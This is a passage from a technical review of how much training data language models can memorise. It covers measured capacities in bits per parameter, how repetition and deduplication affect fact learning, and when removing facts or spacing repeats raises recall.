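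Wang and Kanamori take a more cautious approach, using results from several small models to choose three promising counts and then testing all three at full size. On medical and legal text, the three always included the best of the seven counts in the original tests, for both the 200-million-parameter and 520-million-parameter models. They estimate that this would take 65.6% less compute than testing all seven counts on the largest model, even with the small trials included.

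Scaling laws can replace some of these trials, but their predictions are still rough. When Sedova and colleagues used their law to choose the mix, the median choice wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mix they found, while using a law that ignored repetition wasted 88%.

### Loss and memorisation

All these laws predict loss on held-out text, but not how much of its training text a model will copy, which can increase greatly while the loss hardly changes. If each doubling of the epochs tripled copying, as in Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel's models, four epochs would increase it ninefold. In Muennighoff and colleagues' largest model, four epochs raised the loss by only 0.5%.

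The repetition count that harms loss most differs from the one that makes a text easiest for the model to recite. When a model sees a tiny pool of text thousands of times, its loss on other text can partly recover because the pool takes up little of its capacity, but it has probably memorised the pool very thoroughly. The lower loss therefore doesn't protect someone whose phone number is in the pool.

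The laws also don't account for facts that appear only in the discarded text, such as the figures on the Indian village pages. The model would not learn these facts however many times it trained on the remaining text.

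## Measuring how much a model can store

To measure a model's capacity, researchers train it on invented data whose information content they know exactly. The two best-known measurements give about 3.6 and about 2 bits per parameter.

### Random strings

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of 64 tokens. They drew each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so the models could improve only by storing particular strings.

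A choice among 2,048 tokens carries 11 bits, so a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The amount stored is the number of bits the trained model saves when it compresses the strings. For N strings the total is

$$\text{bits stored} = 704N + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_i),$$

where p(x<sub>i</sub>) is the probability the model assigns to string i.

The total amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter across model sizes. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 35,700 strings.

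Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no training data.

These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the parameter values that store the most. They also depend on heavy repetition. Each model trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings per step, so in a dataset of 35,700 strings, each one would have appeared about 57,000 times. With 8 million strings, each appearing about 256 times, one model stored a little over half as much as it did from smaller datasets. Morris and colleagues expected the amount stored to keep rising with more training.

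### Real text beyond capacity

Morris and colleagues then trained models on FineWeb text. As the dataset grew towards a model's capacity, the model became worse at predicting new text. Once the data exceeded capacity, the model's predictions improved rapidly and the amount it had memorised, measured against a stronger reference model, began to fall. One explanation they offer is that a model without room to store every text separately has to save space by learning what the texts have in common.

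The researchers had removed duplicates, including those created when they cut the text into 64-token sequences. On the largest datasets, the models completed training sequences hardly more often than unseen ones, so ordinary prediction could account for almost all the apparent copying. This result is an average, so the models may still have memorised a few sequences.

They also tested whether someone could tell from a model's loss on a sequence if that sequence had been in its training data. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on about 19 million sequences, the test scored 0.96, where guessing would score 0.5. With about 171 million sequences, it scored 0.55.

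### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage of facts. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote these up in English sentences. They counted only the tokens that carry facts, since a stock phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" contains no knowledge about anyone. Their capacity ratio is

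$$R = \frac{N\log_2\dfrac{N_0}{e^{p_1}} + N\log_2\dfrac{S_0}{e^{p_2}}}{P},$$

where N is the number of people, N<sub>0</sub> the 160 million possible names, S<sub>0</sub> the number of possible sets of attributes, and P the number of parameters. p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> are the model's losses on names and attributes. A model that knows every attribute has a p<sub>2</sub> of 0 and gets log<sub>2</sub> S<sub>0</sub>, or 47.6 bits, for each person. A model that only guesses gets nothing. With 10 million people, each name adds about 4 bits, so the whole set contains about 516 million bits.

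The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when they saw each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter when they saw it 100 times. Any statement of the fact counted, whatever its wording. In the main experiments the wording changed almost every time, but repeating one fixed wording gave similar capacity. Compressing the trained models to 8 bits per parameter did not reduce capacity, while compressing them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

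Adding other text had a much larger effect. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were "junk", the amount of useful knowledge stored fell by a factor of 20 after 100 exposures, 3 after 300, and 1.3 after 1,000. Placing a special token before every useful text reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The model learned on its own which source was worth storing, and Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a web address that marks a page as coming from Wikipedia.

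### Why the figures differ

Morris and colleagues count every bit of a random string, after tens of thousands of exposures in the example above. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, after at most 1,000 exposures, and the model must also learn to recognise those facts in varied English sentences. Capacity is defined as a maximum over all possible data, so a lower figure for biographies is compatible with a higher one for random strings. However, the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter contradicts Allen-Zhu and Li's broader statement that models can store "only" 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, if that statement is read as a limit on every kind of information.

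Later measurements vary more widely. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to examples with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (Nguyen, Norman and Reddy, 2026) used random strings of ones and zeros, some much more frequent than others, and found 0.5 to 1 bits per parameter.

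In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models on random subject-relation-object facts and searched for the smallest model that could recall them all. They argue that earlier studies underestimated capacity because they trained models for too short a time and did too little tuning. In particular, Morris and colleagues fixed the number of training steps, so each string appeared less often as the dataset grew.

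Basareh and colleagues also dispute that the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of facts, but they don't count the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that memorised it had 4,617 parameters outside the table and about 316,000 inside it, because every subject had its own token. With the table included, the model stored about 2.2 bits per parameter, and the figure stayed between 2.04 and 2.19 across the six largest datasets.

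| Study | Training data | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings of tokens | 3.5–3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, larger datasets | 2.04–2.19 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.78 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Random binary strings | 0.5–1 |

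*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two best-known figures into a range of 2 to 4 bits. The lower results show that no single value applies to every kind of data and training.

### Capacity compared with the training text

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store

$$8\times10^{9}\times3.6 = 28.8\times10^{9}\ \text{bits},$$

or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues put the 15 trillion tokens used to train one such model at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Their figure allows less than half a byte per token, so the uncompressed text would be several times larger still. Counting tokens avoids this problem: the model has room for one bit per 520 tokens, or about two bits for a 1,000-token page. Two bits can distinguish only four possibilities. With 2 bits per parameter instead of 3.6, the model would have even less room.

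Such a model can still reproduce some passages because it doesn't divide its capacity equally across its training text. Suppose storing a passage takes 3 bits per token beyond what the model can predict from general knowledge. A 50-token passage then needs 150 bits, and the model could store 192 million of them if it stored nothing else. Together, those passages would make up less than 0.1% of its training tokens. If each appeared 100 times, the copies would make up about 6%.

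Training favours storing passages with many copies because every occurrence adds to the loss. Storing a licence that appears 10,000 times might take 150 bits of capacity and reduce the loss by 150 bits at each appearance. Storing a page that appears once takes the same capacity but reduces the loss only once.

In practice, much of a model's capacity goes to grammar, common knowledge and other patterns. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the capacity left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count. The argument is theoretical, but the twentyfold loss in the junk-text experiment is consistent with it.

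### Exposures needed per fact

A fact can fit within a model's capacity and still appear too rarely for the model to learn it. In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained models on a table of real companies and measured how many facts each could recall with at least 95% accuracy. With fewer than about 35 passes over the data, the models could hardly memorise any set of facts that accurately. With more passes, capacity rose quickly, then levelled off at about 1,000 passes. Lu and colleagues estimated that a model would need a trillion parameters to memorise the 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 passes.

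Two studies planted invented facts in ordinary pretraining text, which is closer to how models are trained in practice. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), the accuracy of 360-million-parameter models rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off after around 1,000 exposures. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models rarely learned facts they saw eight times or fewer in natural text, and that most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures.

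The number of exposures needed for memorisation also depends on the model and the test. In the Hubble experiments, one copy of a question with its answer was enough to raise accuracy on some benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer presentations to memorise a random string. When they replaced all the strings partway through training, models learned the new ones faster than the originals. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new strings after a single presentation. Exposure counts from small models may therefore overestimate how many exposures large models need late in training.

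### Thresholds in mixed data

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that the number of facts a model learns from a small dataset can jump sharply, rather than rise gradually, as the dataset's share of training grows. They trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and web text. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the facts when 1.28 million biographies made up 30% of the training text, but 80% of them when the share was 40%. Increasing the model's size at a fixed share produced a similar jump.

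Longer training barely helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues extended some runs until each biography had appeared hundreds of times, or in one case about 3,000 times, but recall stayed near zero.

They explain the threshold as a problem of packing a knapsack. With limited room, the model should use each bit of capacity where it lowers the loss most. If the biographies make up a share r of the data and each fact appears with probability p within them, a bit spent on a fact lowers the loss by rp. A bit spent on web text is worth less as capacity M grows, because the model has already learned the most useful patterns. Storing facts becomes worthwhile when

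$$rp > (1-r)\,\frac{\alpha A}{M^{\alpha+1}},$$

where A and α describe how loss on web text falls with capacity. All the biographies are equally frequent, so they pass the threshold together. Real facts vary in frequency and difficulty, and Gu and colleagues expect less sudden changes in ordinary data.

The formula implies that the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact is proportional to 1/M<sup>α+1</sup>. Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.283 and measured 1.152. At the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. For three families of open models, the popularity of the Wikipedia topics that the models could answer questions about also followed a power law.

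Forgetting may help explain the threshold, along with limited capacity. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, added new tasks to the training data of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and only the larger ones learned the rare and complex tasks. In simpler simulations, small models briefly learned a rare task each time it appeared, then forgot it while training on common ones. Larger models retained enough from each appearance to build on it at the next. If this forgetting caused the threshold, the spacing between exposures would matter as well as total capacity.

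Discarding facts from the training data can therefore increase the number a model learns. Gu and colleagues kept a random 56.25% of the biographies but held their total share of training fixed, so each one appeared more often. Recall across the original set rose from near zero to 39.8%. It stayed near zero when they kept 62.5%, and reached 23.5% when they kept 25%, close to the maximum possible with a subset that small.

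They also tried shortening the facts. They added entries giving only a name, birth date and occupation to a set of Wikipedia biographies, without increasing the biographies' total share of the training data. In the best case, the model learned about 20 times as many birth dates.

### Predicting recall

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, tried to predict which facts a model would recall from its training data alone. They searched the data of 24 models for the two names in each of 12,671 facts, such as a company and the city of its headquarters, and calculated

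$$I(s,o) = P(s,o)\log_2\frac{P(s,o)}{P(s)\,P(o)}.$$

P(s,o) is the share of documents that mention both names, and P(s) and P(o) are the shares that mention each. The score is higher for specific facts, whose names seldom appear apart. Suppose two names appear together in 1,000 of a million documents. The score is 0.0080 if each name appears in 2,000 documents overall, and falls to 0.0013 if each appears in 20,000.

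Jiang and colleagues put this score on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1, then raised it to the power 1 + 1/log<sub>2</sub> Φ, where Φ is the number of parameters. For models with more than a billion parameters, the result explained over 70% of the variation in accuracy between groups of facts with similar scores. For the largest Pythia model, counting shared documents explained 60% of the variation. Adding specificity raised this to 85.3%, and adding model size raised it only to 85.6%.

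That small gain doesn't show that size is unimportant. Jiang and colleagues fitted a separate line for each model, and size can't explain why one model recalls some facts and not others. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, compared models of different sizes by asking them for scholarly references on 24 topics. They fitted the accuracy of the references with

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(\alpha\log_{10}P + \beta\log_{10}S + \gamma),$$

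where P is the number of parameters, S the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and 74% to 94% within a single family.

Even for the highest-scoring facts, the four models that Jiang and colleagues examined most closely answered only 53% to 63% of questions correctly. The researchers interpret this as a limit on what pretraining can teach. The test may also have lowered the figure, because it averaged over 20 phrasings of each question and sampled answers at random. The exposure counts are also too high, because a document can mention a company and a city without saying that the company has its headquarters there.

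### Exposures lost to deduplication

If a model needs dozens of exposures to learn a fact, deduplication can remove exposures it needs. The effect depends on how many independently written texts state the fact and on how much the rest of the corpus shrinks. Removing exact copies left 22.4% of CuraWeb's documents. If deduplication shrinks a corpus to that fraction of its size and the developer still trains on as many tokens as before, the model trains on the remaining text about 4.5 times.

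| Where the fact appears | Exposures before | Texts left | Exposures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 30 copies of one news report | 30 | 1 | 4.5 |
| The same 30 copies and 10 other pages | 40 | 11 | 49 |

The results in *What the Loss Curve Misses* suggest that the model might have learned the fact in the second row before deduplication but probably wouldn't afterwards. The fact in the third row would be slightly easier to learn. If the developer also removed semantic duplicates, only one of its 11 texts might remain, and its exposures would fall to 4.5 as well.

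Exact copies of a fact are probably less useful for training than varied versions of it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared training on one repeated sentence with training on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. Models trained on the repeated sentence could often give an approximately correct answer, but did worse when they had to apply the fact or combine it with others.

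Varied wording can take up more capacity, though. Lu and colleagues found that learning a fact in both directions, from company to registration number and back, was about as hard for a model as learning two unrelated facts. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) similarly found that biographies and question-and-answer versions of the same facts competed for capacity in a 35-million-parameter model. Keeping several versions of a fact can therefore make it more useful to a model but leave less room for other facts.

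## Deriving the amount of data from capacity

A model's capacity limits how many facts it can hold, so a developer who has measured that capacity could in principle use it to decide how much data to keep. The calculation is simple for invented facts of equal size, but for ordinary text it depends on several quantities that nobody knows well. Developers therefore still choose the amount by testing.

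### The limit on facts

Suppose a model can store S bits, and each fact takes b bits and cannot be inferred from the others. The model can then hold at most about

$$\frac{S}{b}$$

facts without error. For example, a random six-digit number takes about 20 bits, because it is one of a million possibilities and 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. At 2 bits per parameter, the figure that Allen-Zhu and Li measured after 1,000 exposures, a model with 110 million parameters stores 220 million bits. That is enough for 11 million six-digit numbers.

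If the source contains 22 million such facts, the model has room for half of them. Deleting half of the documents at random would not necessarily halve the number of facts. If each fact appears in ten separate documents, only about one fact in 1,000 would lose all ten, so nearly all 22 million would remain. To get down to 11 million, the developer has to choose which facts to remove.

The limit also assumes that the model needs no storage to keep track of which questions it can answer. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) gives a formula for this extra storage. If the model stores the answers to one in every 100 possible questions, recording which ones takes about 8 more bits per fact. The 110-million-parameter model then has room for about 7.8 million facts instead of 11 million.

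The number of bits a fact needs depends partly on how reliably the model must reject false claims. In *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider a model that scores each claim and accepts those above a threshold. They assume that the true claims are random and make up a tiny share of the plausible ones. They prove that a model that stores R bits per fact and accepts every true claim must also accept at least a fraction 2<sup>−R</sup> of the false ones. With 20 bits per fact, that minimum is about one false claim in a million. With 10 bits, it is one in 1,024, but the same model can store 22 million facts.

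### How too many facts can lower recall

Suppose the training data contain 22 million six-digit numbers, each appearing equally often, and the model has 220 million bits to store them. It could store 11 million numbers in full and ignore the rest. It could also store the first three digits of every number, but it would have to guess the other three and get only about 22,000 numbers right.

Training does not favour the better outcome, because the total loss is 220 million bits in both cases. The loss is 20 bits for a number the model has not memorised at all, 10 bits for one it has half memorised and 0 for one it has fully memorised.

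Storing every fact imperfectly is not always so wasteful. Wang, Xu and Guo use a standard result from information theory for the number of bits per fact needed to keep the error rate down to D:

$$R(D)=\log_2 K-h_2(D)-D\log_2(K-1),$$

where K is the number of possible answers and h<sub>2</sub>(D) = −D log<sub>2</sub> D − (1 − D) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − D). With a million possible answers and 10 bits per fact, the lowest possible error rate is about 45%.

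| Use of the 220 million bits | Correct answers out of 22 million |
|---|---|
| Store half the numbers in full | 11 million |
| Store half of every number | 22,000 |
| Use the best possible code | 12.1 million |

The best code does slightly better than storing half the numbers in full, because it can make whichever errors save the most space.

Wang, Xu and Guo therefore argue that extra facts need not harm an ideal learner, because it could ignore the ones it had no room for. They call the limit "a capacity scale, not an optimal training size". Extra facts do harm when the model has to spread its memory over all of them, or when the facts interfere with each other.

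They also trained several language models on random facts with ten possible answers each, adjusting only an adapter, a small set of added parameters. With an adapter of fixed size, the error rate on the training facts rose towards the 90% expected from guessing as the number of facts grew. Larger adapters held more facts before this happened. The error rate would also rise if a model recalled the same number of facts from a larger set, so the rise doesn't prove that the extra facts did harm. To show harm, researchers have to remove some facts and find that the model then recalls more in total.

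### Removing facts so that the model recalls more

Gu and colleagues found such an effect when they trained a model on 56.25% of their invented biographies. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) studied it more generally in *Cram Less to Fit More*. They found that accuracy falls below the capacity limit whenever the facts in the training data contain more information than the model can store, and falls further when some facts are much more frequent than others.

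The effect of uneven frequencies is surprising, because they should lead the model to concentrate on the common facts instead of partly storing every fact. A likely explanation for the opposite result is that training keeps repeating common facts long after the model has learned them, while rare facts appear too seldom to be learned. Common facts may also interfere with rare ones. Smith and colleagues cite work by Yin and colleagues in which common facts suppressed recall of related but rarer ones.

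As a remedy, Ye and colleagues select training data by the model's loss, which limits the number of facts and evens out their frequencies. According to the lay summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the method skips facts that take up space but can't be learned, and puts more emphasis on rare facts that the model can learn. On partly synthetic data, it raised accuracy to the capacity limit.

The researchers also trained a 110-million-parameter model from scratch on an annotated version of Wikipedia. With their selection method, the model recalled 1.3 times as many facts about entities as with standard training. Its recall matched that of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full dataset. The selection did not harm general language ability.

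The larger model had almost 12 times as many parameters but recalled only about 1.3 times as many facts as the small model with standard training. If capacity had been the main limit on both models, the gap should have been much wider. Something else probably limited the larger model, such as how often each fact appeared during training.

In the abstract, Ye and colleagues say they selected data using the training loss alone, but they do not say what share of Wikipedia they kept, or whether they calculated that share from capacity or found it by trial. The loss can rank facts without an estimate of S or b, but someone still has to decide how many to drop. The result therefore supports the idea that a model can have too many facts to learn, but it is not an example of calculating a retention ratio from bits per parameter.

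### The case for memorising rare examples

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that a learner may have to memorise the labels of rare examples, in the counterfactual sense of memorisation, to predict nearly as well as possible. This is a reason to be careful about which examples to drop.

Suppose a classifier is trained on 10,000 labelled photos of birds, in which 1,000 species appear only once. If each of these species also makes up about one in 10,000 future photos, together they account for a tenth of those photos. A classifier that treats the single photos as noise will probably get most of that tenth wrong. Some of the single photos may be mislabelled, but the classifier has no way to identify which, so it will be most accurate if it memorises them all.

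The argument depends on real data containing a large share of rare and atypical examples. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) describes this as informally known. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

Feldman's theorem is about classification, but Ghosh and colleagues report something similar for models that generate text. They trained 18 open models on artificial languages. By the time a model was best at predicting new strings, it had usually memorised some of the training strings. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare things can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

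Feldman is also a co-author of *Cram Less to Fit More*, and the two papers conflict less than they might seem to. Feldman's argument shows what a learner loses by failing to memorise rare examples, but a full model can memorise another fact only by losing something else. Evening out how often facts appear helps because it moves training time from common facts the model already knows to rarer ones. Both papers therefore give reasons not to use most of the training budget on repeats of common facts.

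Counting distinct facts and weighting them by frequency can still lead to different conclusions about which facts to drop. Suppose users ask about half of the 22 million facts ten times as often as the other half, and the model has room for only 11 million. It can answer 91% of questions if it stores the popular half, but only 9% if it stores the unpopular half. A count of distinct facts scores both models at 50%. Feldman's argument weights accuracy by how often each example occurs, so the model that stores the popular half scores higher.

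### Theory on when pruning helps

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2026), in *Why Less Is More (Sometimes)*, analyse a classifier that learns to separate two groups of examples. In simulations, they varied the share of examples kept from datasets of 100 or 5,000 examples, with either accurate or inaccurate labels. Keeping every example gave the lowest error in three of the four cases. With 5,000 examples and accurate labels, the classifier did best when trained on a small selection of difficult examples.

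Dohmatob and colleagues use the theory to explain conflicting results from training language models on mathematics problems. In one, a model trained on 1,000 selected problems scored 56.7% on a competition, compared with 53.3% for a model trained on the full pool of 59,000. On the hardest competition questions, however, other studies found that accuracy rose with more data, from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 52.1% with 10,000 and 64.9% with a million. They suggest that the original model was already good at most of the problems, so it needed only some difficult practice, but was weak on the hardest ones, for which it needed more examples of every kind.

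This theory doesn't carry over easily to facts. In Dohmatob and colleagues' setup, a single rule determines all the correct labels, so the classifier can learn from the remaining examples what it would have learned from a discarded one. No such rule links the figures on the Indian village pages. The theory therefore supports removing some practice problems for a skill the model has nearly mastered, but it is little help in deciding how many separate facts to keep.

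### Why developers still tune the amount

Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the calculated amount of data. The next table shows how many of the 22 million 20-bit facts would fit in the 110-million-parameter model.

| Bits per parameter | Share of capacity available for facts | Facts that fit | Share of the 22 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 11 million | 50% |
| 1 | All | 5.5 million | 25% |
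| 2 | One tenth | 1.1 million | 5% |
| 1 | One tenth | 0.55 million | 2.5% |

The one-tenth share is only an illustration. All four rows are plausible, but they differ by a factor of 20. A developer would probably get a more precise answer by training small models at a few different ratios.

Ordinary text also does not divide into facts of known size. A sentence takes up less capacity if the model can infer part of it from what it has already learned. In Xu, Guo and colleagues' example, a model that has learned that Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol can infer that Carol is Alice's grandmother. It needs to store only two facts and a rule, however many pages mention that relationship.

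Researchers can label the facts in a corpus. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a Wikipedia-based corpus with every entity mention marked, along with 12 models trained on it. Such labels let researchers count how often a fact appears during training, but not measure how many bits it takes up. In the *LMEnt* models, frequency was important but did not fully explain which facts the models learned.

A model's capacity also has to hold its knowledge of language. Xu, Guo and colleagues divide the information that a model retains about its training data into three parts:

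$$\text{total} = \text{rules} + \text{facts the rules do not imply} + \text{excess memorisation}.$$

Excess memorisation is the information a model stores about which examples happened to be in its training set, beyond what is true of the world. When the model's total capacity is fixed, storing more information about rules leaves less room for facts, even without excess memorisation.

To illustrate this, they trained models on invented family-style relations, keeping the number of training facts the same but varying the number of rules the facts followed (16, 256 or 6,400). With more rules, a model of a given size accepted more false claims at a threshold low enough to accept every true one. Larger models made fewer such errors. The experiment supports the idea that rules and facts compete for capacity, but it didn't measure how many bits went to each. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*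 adds that training methods which discourage overfitting also reduce the capacity available for random facts.

A developer could measure the model's remaining capacity directly by adding invented facts to the real corpus until the model stopped recalling more of them. This is probably the best solution to the problem of shared capacity, but it takes several training runs, so it would replace one set of trials with another.

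Another difficulty is that a model may run out of training before it runs out of room. If a model with P parameters stores c bits in each and trains on D tokens, the number of facts it can learn is at most

$$\min\left(\frac{cP}{b},\ \frac{D}{tE}\right),$$

where t is the number of tokens it takes to state a fact and E is the number of exposures needed to learn it. The table assumes 1 bit per parameter, 20 bits and 20 tokens per fact, and 100 exposures.

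| Model | Training tokens | Facts it has room for | Facts it sees often enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million parameters | 2.2 billion | 5.5 million | 1.1 million |
| 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 400 million | 7.5 billion |

The small model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla law is often taken to recommend, and runs out of exposures long before it reaches capacity. Removing some facts could help by giving the others more exposures, but we could not work out how many to remove from the capacity limit. The larger model trains for much longer relative to its size. Even if only a tenth of its text stated facts, it would see 750 million of them often enough to learn, almost twice as many as it can store. Capacity is therefore more likely to be the limit in long training runs, which are now common.

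*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) makes a similar distinction for loss. It proposes a scaling law with three regimes, each limited mainly by computation, data or model size. A developer could use such a law to check whether model size is the main limit before calculating anything from the model's capacity. But the law predicts loss, and a model can reach the same loss with very different numbers of facts, as with the six-digit numbers.

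The number of exposures is easier to control than the number of bits in a fact. A developer who knows where a fact occurs can repeat it or remove copies until it appears about as often as needed. But estimates of how many exposures a model needs vary widely.

Even an exact calculation would not address what many developers care about. They usually choose a dataset by its benchmark scores, and many of those benchmarks test reasoning or reading more than recall. Developers can also let a model look things up in external documents, which Xu, Guo and colleagues mention as a way to reduce how much it has to memorise. But a developer who cares about facts can add a test of recall to the usual benchmarks. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that selecting data for recall need not harm general language ability, at least in a small model trained on Wikipedia.

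### Using the model's memory during training

Some researchers have tried to avoid both the calculation and the usual trials by tracking what a model has memorised as it trains. One advantage is that the measurement comes from the model being trained. *Accelerating Large Language Model Pretraining via LFR Pedagogy* (2024) points out that selecting text by its embeddings requires a separate, already trained model. The selection works well only if that model represents texts much as the model being trained does.

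Ghosh and colleagues propose memorisation-aware training, which reduces how often a model sees a string once it has memorised it. They define memorisation by comparing two losses:

1. Train a model without the string and record the lowest loss it ever reaches on that string. This is the best it can do by learning the language from other strings.
2. Train a model with the string included. When its loss on the string falls below the recorded value, the string counts as memorised.
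3. Train on that string less often from then on, and spend the time on strings that the model has not yet memorised.

For example, if the best loss without training on a string is 0.9, the string counts as memorised once its training loss drops to 0.8. Measuring that best loss directly would mean retraining a model for every string, so Ghosh and colleagues estimated it from the loss on a held-out string that the artificial grammar generates about as often. Such strings had similar losses on average. Web text has no grammar that specifies these frequencies, so a developer would need another way to find comparable texts.

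In experiments, the method reduced memorisation, made learning more even across strings, and often improved average performance on new strings. The amount of text in use changes during training instead of following a fixed retention ratio, and easily memorised strings get fewer exposures than difficult ones.

Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, instead ask how long a model takes to forget a text, and suggest waiting about that long before repeating it. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text without repeats. At several points during training, they compared its loss on text it had already seen with its loss on new text. The advantage for seen text was largest about 0.15 billion tokens after the model trained on it, and had mostly disappeared after 1 to 5 billion tokens. The pattern was the same after 20 billion tokens of training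 as after 500 billion.

This measurement suggests a minimum size for a dataset. If a developer repeats the data in the same order, the gap between two exposures to a text is the length of the dataset. Zuo and colleagues' reasoning therefore implies that the dataset should have at least as many tokens as the model trains on before it forgets a text. For their model, that is 1 to 5 billion tokens, or 1% to 5% of a 100-billion-token source.

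They tested the idea by repeating 0.8 billion tokens of mathematics, mixed with different amounts of web text, and measuring accuracy on a set of mathematics problems.

| Length of one pass, in tokens | Share of web text | Passes at which accuracy peaked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | 6% | About 30 |
| 0.95 billion | 16% | About 125 |
| 1.6 billion | 50% | About 175 |

Lengthening each pass to 3.2 billion tokens made little further difference. In a separate comparison, the model's loss fell as quickly on repeated text as on new text when the repeats were 4 billion tokens apart, although the loss remained higher. All these models were trained on the mathematics text for far more than the usual four epochs.

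In the mathematics experiment, the longer passes also contained more web text, so spacing may not have caused the improvement. Zuo and colleagues found that adding just 6% of web text made the model far more accurate than training on mathematics alone, although it hardly changed the spacing. They attribute that gain to variety. Accuracy was highest with passes of 0.95 billion tokens, slightly shorter than the 1 to 5 billion their measurement suggests. They describe the results as preliminary and leave an automatic schedule to future work.

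A dataset that meets Zuo and colleagues' minimum is long enough for the model to forget each text between passes, but it can still exceed the capacity limit by containing more facts than the model can hold. They measured forgetting by average loss, not by whether the model could recite the text, so a model that has seen the same problems 125 times may still be able to recite some of them even if its average loss suggests that it has forgotten most of the text.
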